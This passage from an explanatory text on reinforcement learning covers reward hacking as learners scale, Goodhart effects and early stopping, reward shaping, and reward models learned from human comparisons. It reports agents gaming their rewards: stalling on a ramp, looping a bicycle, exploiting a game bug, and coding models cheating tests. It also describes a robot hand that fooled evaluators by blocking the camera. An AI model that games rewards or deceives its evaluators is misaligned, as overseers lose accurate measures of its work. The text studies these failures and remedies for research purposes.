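People know things that would help a stalled learner. A traffic engineer knows that shorter intervals go with shorter green lights, and a driver stuck in snow knows to rock the car back and forth. Designers can supply this knowledge of equipment and physics through a demonstration or a better starting policy, without changing the reward. Knowing social norms would not help in Mountain Car, because no rule about how to treat other people implies that the car should first drive away from its goal.

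## What happens when the learner gets stronger

A learner too weak to get past policy B never reaches policy D, which would harm drivers on the side street. With better exploration or more training, the same learner may pass through C, the policy the city wants, and go on to D, which undoes all the city's gains. A team that gets a learner out of a local optimum can therefore cause reward hacking without changing the reward.

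### Telling the two failures apart

A developer needs two measurements to tell which failure has occurred. One compares the policy's proxy return with the best known return on the same reward. The other tracks the true objective, or at least something important that the reward leaves out, such as the speed on the side street. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging such task metrics separately from the training reward.

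| | True performance good | True performance bad |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score high | The policy works as intended (C, before anybody has seen D) | Reward hacking (D) |
| Proxy score low | The reward undervalues good behaviour (C, once D is known) | The learner has not mastered its own reward (A or B) |

Policy C appears twice because "high" depends on the best score known so far. Until someone sees D, C's mean speed of 41.0 km/h is the highest known, and C looks like a plain success. Once D reaches 45.0 km/h, C falls short on the proxy, although its behavior hasn't changed.

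When the proxy score and the true performance are both poor, the developer should examine the learner before the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether the environment carries out the action that the policy chose, since a fault there can look like poor learning. Longer training may then reveal a plateau, and a demonstration may reveal a failure of exploration. When the proxy score is high but the true performance is bad, more training will not help, and the developer should look for a loophole in the reward or a bug in the simulator. A short scripted policy that reproduces the impossible behaviour would confirm a bug. When the proxy score is low but the true performance is good, the developer should save the policy and repair the reward before training further, because more training would push the policy away from what people want.

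A learner's behaviour alone doesn't show whether its reward or its exploration is at fault, as Jueng (2026) demonstrates with a teaching tool in *Q-Learning Lab*. A learner crosses a grid of 25 cells to reach a goal worth 10 points, and loses 0.1 points with each step. Two pits end the episode and normally carry a 10-point penalty. If a student changes the pit reward to +5, the learner goes into the pits, and the student may conclude that the new reward is at fault. But with the tool's discount factor of 0.95, the shortest route to a pit is worth 4.0 and the shortest route to the goal 6.4, so the best policy is still to go to the goal. The learner has explored too little, and the pits are closer to the start (four steps) than the goal is (eight). If the student raises the pit reward to +20, the shortest route to a pit is worth 16.9, and going there becomes the best policy. More exploration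 would correct the learner's behaviour at +5, but at +20 it would only make the learner enter the pits more reliably.

Jueng could compute the exact best policy because the grid is so small. For a real controller, the developer has to use the best score from a hand-written program, a human operator or a longer training run instead. That score is only a lower bound on the best possible score, so a policy that beats it may still be stuck in a local optimum.

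### Nine flawed rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues, whose three kinds of faulty proxy appeared earlier, systematically studied how reward hacking changes as learners become more capable. They built four simulated tasks and nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. They trained each policy on a proxy alone, then scored it with a second reward that represented the true objective.

In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic task, it decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane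 along a river and shoots at enemies.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true return fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
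| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the neural networks. They changed the networks' width and depth, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the proxy return generally rose, but for five of the nine proxies the true return fell. The researchers designed the proxies to be flawed, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary rewards go wrong.

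They also varied capability in three other ways:

- *Training time.* In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training at first raised both returns and then lowered the true one. The table counts this proxy as harmless, so the count appears to rest on the tests of network size.
- *Precision of action.* In the traffic task, the researchers rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy return about the same and lowered the true return.
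- *Quality of observation.* In the epidemic task, more random testing gave the policy a better picture of the infections. The true return fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

In the last two tests the proxy return did not clearly rise, so these declines are not obviously hacks under the formal definition. The proxy gave the learner no incentive to avoid the worse policy.

Some of the results are failures only if one accepts the researchers' choice of true objective. In the epidemic task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true return fell because restricting people before an outbreak is visible is politically damaging, but many public health officials would still prefer their policy. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more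 insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Even so, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which makes it a failure for a patient who has to keep costs down, though perhaps still good medicine for others.

In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy. Some agents, though, found a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level while the game keeps running, which let them survive without shooting or flying.

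### The car that never merges

In one traffic experiment, the reward was mean speed, and cars on a ramp had to join a busy highway. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front, so each car that merges delays the cars behind it. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there, which avoided delaying the highway traffic.

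An example with invented figures shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and the policy controls one car on the ramp. Each car has 600 metres to travel, and the simulation ends after 300 seconds.

| Behaviour | Highway cars | Ramp car | Mean speed (proxy) | Mean travel time (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 24 s |
| The car stops on the ramp | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 28.5 m/s | 34 s |

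Stopping instead of merging raises the speed of 19 cars by 5 m/s each and lowers one car's speed by 25 m/s. With fewer than five cars on the highway, merging would score higher, so the reward is faulty only when the road is busy. Mean travel time includes the stranded car's full delay, whereas that car's contribution to mean speed can't fall below zero, however long it waits.

Braking to a halt is so simple that even a tiny network could represent it. The small networks probably merged because their training never converged on stopping. It got stuck at a mediocre proxy score, with behavior that happened to be good for traffic.

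Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. Below some network size, the cars merge and the true return is good. Above it, the proxy return jumps and the true return drops. The change may be sudden partly because a car either merges or doesn't, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. Each network was trained separately, so the comparison does not show that a single policy would switch suddenly during training. But a developer who tests small networks and extrapolates the trend can be badly wrong about a large one.

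A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 trial runs, once for a policy less than 1% of the way through training and once for the policy with the highest proxy return. The correlation was lower for the trained policy, but it was still high for most proxies, including some that led to hacking. Only the mean-speed proxy at the ramp had a negative correlation. A correlation check might have exposed that proxy, but it would have missed others that failed later.

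### Looking for aberrant policies

The true reward may be hard to measure once a policy is in use, so Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies came from small or medium-sized networks. In the mean-speed task, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. One of the researchers labelled the other policies by comparing their true returns and left out the ambiguous ones.

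The detectors measure how differently the trusted policy and the unknown policy would act in the situations the unknown policy meets. Some average this difference over a run, and others take its range. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Flawed reward | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Range of difference (Hellinger) |
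|---|---|---|
| Ramp, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, speed near the merge only | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, mean speed | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and none was best on every task. These baselines measure how unusual a policy is, which is a poor guide to harm. At the junction, C and D both differ from the trusted policy B, but only D hurts anyone. Pan and colleagues add that if developers train policies to satisfy a detector, the policies will learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

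### Why the true return rises and then falls

Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often it occurs in small artificial tasks, such as grids, trees and environments with random transitions. They made proxies by mixing a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. For each proxy, they found the best policy under a bonus for randomness, then gradually reduced the bonus, so that the policy went from almost random to almost optimal for the proxy. They calculated these policies instead of learning them by trial and error, so there was no learning process that could stall.

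In 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of task and proxy, the true return rose and then fell. The rate depends on how the researchers sampled their rewards, so it doesn't carry over to rewards that people design. The declines tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the discount factor gave more weight to the distant future. The number of states made no significant difference.

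Their explanation uses the geometry behind the hackability theorem. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts of each action in each state, and each return grows in a fixed direction. The points of all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A policy reaches a side when it stops taking some action in some state, because that action's count there cannot fall below zero.

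As a two-dimensional example, suppose the learner is walking across a field and its proxy return grows as it moves east. It walks 100 metres east, reaches a fence that runs 60° south of east, and follows the fence because that still takes it east. The table gives the gains in proxy return and true return for two possible true objectives.

| | First 100 m, due east | Next 100 m, along the fence |
|---|---|---|
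| Proxy return | +100 | +50 |
| True return, if it grows 20° north of east | +94 | +17 |
| True return, if it grows 40° north of east | +77 | −17 |

Until the learner reaches a constraint on which policies are possible, optimising the proxy also improves any true objective less than 90° from it. The constraint turns the learner away from its original direction, and the angle between the two objectives then starts to matter. A real task has many dimensions and many constraints. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the steepest path, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next, so the path turns further from the proxy's own direction. A decline in the true objective therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

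*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a statistical account that focuses on the proxy's errors. If large errors are rare enough, policies with very high proxy scores are still good. As extreme errors become more common relative to the variation in the true goal, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores come mostly from error.

### Stopping in time

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers are confident that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. If the learner moves at an angle β from the proxy's direction, the worst allowed objective is at an angle of β + θ from the learner's path, and it declines once that sum exceeds 90°. This happens when cos β is less than sin θ, and cos β is just the proxy gain per metre as a fraction of the gain from walking straight in the proxy's direction. Training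 should therefore stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (gain per metre in the proxy's own direction)

Along the fence, the learner gains half as much per metre as it did going east. That ratio of 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.64 for θ = 40°, so the learner should stop at the fence, but it is above the threshold of 0.34 for θ = 20°, so there the learner can go on.

If θ is an upper limit, the true return never falls before the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that this policy has the best worst-case true return of any along the path, provided the proxy gain per unit of distance along the path keeps shrinking. In their experiments, the stopping rule removed the decline in every case.

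The rule can greatly reduce true return, because training stops as soon as any one allowed objective would decline, even if nearly all the others would still improve. The average loss ranged from 10% in the random environments to 44% in a grid with a cliff edge. But in the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the true return.

Designers also have to know θ. If they set it too low, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. A traffic department that thinks mean speed is almost exactly what it wants would choose a small θ and might still get policy D. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also describe a version in which the designers supply more information about the reward when training reaches the stopping point, and training then continues with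 a smaller θ. The rule is also hard to apply to large tasks because calculating the counts takes a lot of computation.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to extremely capable systems. They assume an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's wishes, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An untrained network that makes a robot fall over and lie there is an example of such an uninformed policy. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results, which matches the rise and fall in the smaller tasks. No control policy in the experiments above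 is close to as capable as the theorem assumes.

### Whether stronger learners always hack more

Later work on control tasks partly supports Pan and colleagues. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) trained new policies on their traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks and again found hacking, although the proxy and the true reward were correlated. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested a remedy on similar problems in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. These experiments confirm that policies trained on these tasks are prone to hacking, but they were about remedies and definitions and did not compare weak learners with strong ones.

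*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that if one set of policies contains another, the largest possible gap between proxy and true reward is at least as great in the larger set, because every policy in the smaller set is also in the larger one. A larger network can therefore make a worse hack possible, but a search through its policies may not find that hack.

A larger neural network does not always make a better controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) trained policies to limit systemic risk, the risk of trouble spreading through a network. Some runs stayed stuck because the two parts of the policy failed to coordinate, and more training didn't help, since the estimated gradients were close to zero. A much larger neural network performed no better. By contrast, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali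 and colleagues, 2025) trained networks up to 1,024 layers deep, where most earlier work used two to five. In simulated movement and manipulation tasks, performance rose by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper networks learned different kinds of behaviour from the shallower ones. The agents trained without a designed reward, so the experiment doesn't measure reward hacking.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that hacking gets worse as models improve, because a reward reduces complicated human wishes to a simple score and stronger optimisation finds what the score misses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes against a weak automatic grader. The share of the grader's newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected grew at a similar rate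 for all three sizes.

*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found the opposite trend. Nearly all the models passed the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, also found that larger models hacked less, but even the largest, trained with an improved reward, hacked in 11.9% of cases. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as the games got harder, which suggests that some models cheat because they can't win honestly.

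These results may differ from the traffic experiment because a strong coding model can earn the top score without cheating, since a program that meets its full specification also passes the visible tests. On a busy highway, a car that merges properly scores less than one that stops on the ramp, and a stronger learner is more likely to discover that stopping scores higher. The CARLA driving reward resembles the coding tests because a completed trip scores highest even though the penalty for crashes is tiny, so a better learner should crash less.

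## Reward shaping

A learner that receives no reward until it has finished a long task may never finish it, like the underpowered car in the valley. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The robot arm's grasping reward, which led to the flipped brick, was one of these. Shaping rewards count towards the return, so they can change which policy scores highest.

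### A bicycle that rode in circles

In a well-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). The agent first had to learn to balance, a stage Randløv (1998) describes for Danish readers in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step it received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run it never got further than seven metres. On average an agent fell about 500 times before it could balance, and Randløv stopped the training once it stayed upright for 1,000 seconds.

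Next the agent had to ride to a target a kilometre away. A fall comes soon after the mistake that caused it, but an agent that wanders at random gets no feedback about a target that far away. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for making progress towards the target, and it learned to ride in a loop. *Reward Shaping* (2021), a set of reading notes, explains that there was no penalty for riding away, so the agent earned the reward again on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the target.

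Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined task. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single policy that balanced and reached the target without shaping, so the need for shaping depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### A loop that pays for ever

A corridor is enough to reproduce the fault. The goal is four steps from the start, and reaching it earns 10 points and ends the run. The designer adds 1 point for each step nearer the goal and nothing for a step away, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns

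(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) + 0.99³ × 10 = 3.94 + 9.70 = 13.64

An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns 1 point on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.25

The policy that maximizes this reward never reaches the goal. The designer would have to raise the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to about 48 before walking straight there scored higher.

Giving each bonus only once prevents this kind of accumulation. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour scores highest. Suppose the corridor's designer replaces the other bonuses with a one-time bonus of 3 points for picking up an unneeded tool two steps behind the start. Fetching the tool first earns 12.29, compared with 9.70 for going straight to the goal.

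### Shaping with a potential function

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score, for example minus the number of steps to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

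F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the reward provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. However, a potential that ranks states badly can slow learning.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that the second bracket contributes, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on along the run. After T steps only the two ends remain:

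γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In the corridor, if the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, the four steps of the direct walk give shaping rewards of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. Their discounted sum is exactly 4, which is −Φ(s₀).

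| Behaviour | Task reward only | Bonus of 1 for approaching | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 4.00 |
| Standing still for ever | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The first step forward now earns 1.03 and the step back earns −0.96, so each round trip still earns 0.08 (1.03 − 0.99 × 0.96). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward. Parts of a cycle can earn shaping reward, but the discounted total shaping reward is the same for every policy, so no policy gains by looping.

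Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. According to the abstract, any other added reward of this type "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check. Many designers subtract as much reward for moving away from the goal as they add for approaching it. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, for instance, the reward is proportional to the decrease in the agent's distance from the goal, so it is negative when the distance grows. In the corridor, adding 1 for each step toward the goal and subtracting 1 for each step away would make endless stepping back and forth worth about 0.5, far less than going to the goal.

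### What happens when a run ends

The goal in the corridor has a potential of zero, as the theorem requires. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks of finite length, every state that ends the run must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the term γ^T × Φ(s_T) remains, and the agent gets extra reward for ending in one place instead of another.

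A time limit can leave the same remainder, because it may stop the agent in any state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of navigation with a limited view, calculates that the remainder is at most 4% of the largest potential with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. With a limit of 50 steps, it could be 60%. Designers can remove the remainder by subtracting the last state's discounted potential on the final step.

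In *PhysEDA* (2026), a system for laying out electronic circuits, every run starts from an empty layout, so the shaping adds an amount that depends only on the finished layout. This amount can change which layout scores highest, so it is important that the potential agrees with the simulator that evaluates the result. *PhysEDA* bases its potential on the same distance-decay formula that governs the electrical quantity being simulated.

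However, setting the final potential to zero can mislead an agent early in training. Suppose the corridor has a pit beside the start. Falling in ends the run, so the agent's potential jumps from −4 to 0 and it earns 4 points, while a step towards the goal earns only 1.03. Walking to the goal is still the best policy (13.70 against 4), but an agent that has never reached the goal has no evidence of that. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows the same effect with lava on a grid, using a potential based on straight-line distance. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best possible step forward earns 0.12.

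Adding a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the run changes these incentives without changing the best policy. With 4 added, falling into the pit from the start earns nothing and the first step forward earns 0.99. The last step then loses 3 points, fewer than the 10 earned for reaching the goal.

### Which learners the shaping helps

Shaping of this kind gives the learner information earlier. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the corridor starts with all its estimates at zero. Without shaping, they stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. With shaping, a first step toward the goal earns a reward of 1.03 and a first step away from it earns −0.95, so the estimates favour the right direction at once.

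Adding the potential to a learner's initial Q-values can help it in the same way as potential-based shaping, without changing the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner initialized this way makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The two also behave identically for a broad class of policies. Potential-based shaping is therefore an initial guess about which states are good, which the learner's experience gradually corrects.

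Policy-gradient methods may gain nothing from potential-based shaping. When they use the whole return after an action, shaping adds −Φ(s) to that return whichever action the policy chose in state s. The baseline for that state shifts by the same amount, so the difference between them, which drives the update, does not change. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the shaping terms cancel in this way in PPO, which commonly sums rewards over many steps, and applies its potentials to SAC, an algorithm that learns Q-values. If a well-chosen potential brings no improvement, the learning algorithm may be unable to use it.

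### The junction again

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the given reward, even when that policy is a hack. Suppose the city keeps mean speed as the junction's reward and tries to protect the side street with a potential of −50 for each car waiting there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller loses 49.5 points for each car that joins the queue and gains 50 for each car it releases. This looks like a strong reason to serve the side street, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

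But the formula also gives the controller 0.5 points per step for every car that keeps waiting, because 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5. Over an endless wait, these points add up to 49.5 when discounted to the moment the car joined, which is exactly what the controller lost at that moment. If the side street starts empty, shaping adds nothing to any policy's return in the long run. Policy C still earns 4,100 and policy D, which never releases the side street, still earns 4,500.

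An ordinary penalty of 0.5 points per step for each waiting car is not repaid in this way. Under D, the queue grows by 100 cars an hour, and the penalty lowers the return to about 3,810. Under C, only one or two cars are waiting on average, and the return falls to about 4,025, so C now ranks first. The penalty works because it breaks the invariance that the theorem guarantees. At 0.1 points per car, however, D would still score higher. The city then faces the difficulties of choosing weights for a new proxy.

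Potential-based shaping wouldn't get a controller out of a true local optimum either. When the controller sets the interval and the green time independently, B scores higher than every policy close to it, and shaping shifts all their returns by the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change. A controller that estimates Q-values may still get past B sooner if the potential makes the rarely tried plan look promising from the start, because this improves its search.

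### When distance is a trap

Distance to the goal is the first shaping signal designers try, since they usually need to measure it anyway to tell whether the agent has arrived. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks where the agent must first move away from the goal to reach it. The basic reward is 1 if the agent finishes within a set radius of the goal, and otherwise minus its remaining distance when the run ends. This is in effect potential-based shaping without setting the potential to zero at the end of the run, so the agent earns more for stopping closer to the goal.

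Reaching the goal still scores highest, since every failure scores below zero. But an agent that stops against a wall just short of the goal loses reward whichever way it moves, so the shaped reward has a local optimum that the plain reward for success did not have.

Trott and colleagues call their remedy Sibling Rivalry. The policy makes two attempts from the same start to the same goal, and each attempt treats the place where the other ended as somewhere to avoid. A failed attempt scores

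min[0, (distance from the other attempt's end) − (distance from the goal)]

Suppose the trap is a corner two metres from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. If both attempts end in the corner, ten centimetres apart, each scores −1.9. If one ends in the corner and its sibling ends five metres from the goal and six from the corner, the sibling scores 0, whereas the plain distance reward would have given it −5. The attempt in the corner would score 0 too, so the method leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the update. It makes an exception if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended within a chosen distance of each other. Once the policy regularly reaches the goal, the two distances in the formula are nearly equal, so the reward returns to 1 for success and about 0 for failure.

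They compared the two rewards using PPO, and also tried curiosity methods and hindsight replay, which both learn from the plain success reward. Curiosity methods reward the agent for surprising experiences, and hindsight replay relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up.

| Task | Plain distance reward | Sibling Rivalry | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | Never reached the goal | Found it in all 5 runs | Hindsight replay found it in 1 of 5 runs |
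| Steering a four-legged robot round a U-shaped maze | Stuck at the wall | Found the goal in all 5 runs | Curiosity found it in 2 of 5; hindsight replay in 3 of 5, with poor performance |
| Copying a picture on a 13 × 13 grid | No progress | Learned the task | Hindsight replay learned it quickly; curiosity failed |
| Building a given structure in Minecraft | Stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes | Built accurately, often exactly | Not compared |

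The grid and Minecraft tasks have no walls to go round, and their local optimum comes from the agent's lack of skill early in training. An agent that changes cells at random makes the picture worse more often than better, so with a distance reward it learns to change nothing.

Trott and colleagues chose tasks in which distance rewards mislead, so the table doesn't show how often that happens. Sibling Rivalry also requires complete attempts between updates and control over where each attempt starts. In the hardest U-shaped mazes, it worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for including the closer attempt. A designer with a map of the maze could avoid the trap more directly by measuring the distance along the open path, as one of the potentials in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* does.

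### Adjusting the reward until it works

Many designers train a policy, watch it, change the reward and train again, without using a potential function or proving anything about their bonuses. Several designers of driving rewards worked this way.

A reward that works with one learner may fail with another. In the corridor, a designer who trains with a discount factor of 0.9 will find nothing wrong with the bonus of 1 for approaching. Walking straight to the goal earns 10.73 and stepping back and forth forever earns 5.26, so a well-trained agent goes to the goal. If a colleague reuses the same reward with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns 50.25 and the direct walk 13.64. The designer's tests would not have revealed this fault. Knox and colleagues closely studied a set of driving publications and found that most left out some details of this kind, so a reader could not always tell what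 training setup a reward had been tuned for.

The formula for potential-based shaping includes the discount factor. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which develops progress rewards for precise work with robot arms, extends the formula to continuous time and shows how the factor must change with the length of a step. If the step is halved, the new factor must be the square root of the old one, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995. With that correction, the shaping rewards still add up to a term that depends only on the start and end of the run.

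Potentials can also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* updates its potential as the learner practises, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that such changes leave the best policy the same. For the proof to hold, the potential that the learner receives on arriving in a state must equal the one it gives up on leaving, so that the terms of the telescoping sum still cancel. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* stresses that this guarantee does not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

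The practical benefit of a potential on a real machine is less clear than the theorem. Most early tests used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes in scale. This fits the theory, since scaling a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, while scaling an ordinary bonus can change it. This may matter more than faster training to an engineer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights.

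## Reward models learned from judgements

A designer who watches a policy, changes a reward weight and trains again is turning an opinion about behaviour into a formula, and often makes mistakes in doing so. Reward learning replaces the formula with a second neural network, the reward model. People, or sometimes language models, judge what the policy does, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. The policy then trains on the reward model's output. This is meant to reduce reward hacking, because someone who could not write a good reward for the junction can still tell that policy D is worse than policy C.

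### Learning from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person prefers one, calls them equally good, or cannot compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
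3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

The reward model gives every step a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for one clip and 2 for another, the reward model gives a 73% probability that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices more probable. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps a mistaken choice on an easy pair from distorting the model. To save people's time, they train several reward models on different samples of the choices and ask about the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

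In the standard tasks, the experimenters knew the true reward but hid it from the learner.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good as training on the true reward, but less stable |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | As good as or better than the true reward in some games, but never past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Learned, with less than an hour of human time |
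| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly learned, but changes of background confused the agent |

Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, so the standard tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robots, each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the tasks. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but not how reliably.

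### What an evaluator can see

Human judgement sometimes supplied information that the written reward lacked. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the resulting policy did much better than one trained on comparisons that a program made using the true reward. In Enduro, where random driving rarely overtakes another car, people favoured any progress towards passing one, and the policy beat one trained on the game's score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and that the result was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

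In the same research, a robot trained to grasp objects fooled its evaluators by placing its hand between the camera and the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

The reward model could have predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly and still rewarded the trick. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced it, so the remedy had to change what the evaluators saw. At the junction, evaluators who watched clips from a camera on the main road would prefer policy D. Even with both streets in view, a two-second clip of a queue looks the same whether the light has been red for ten seconds or an hour.

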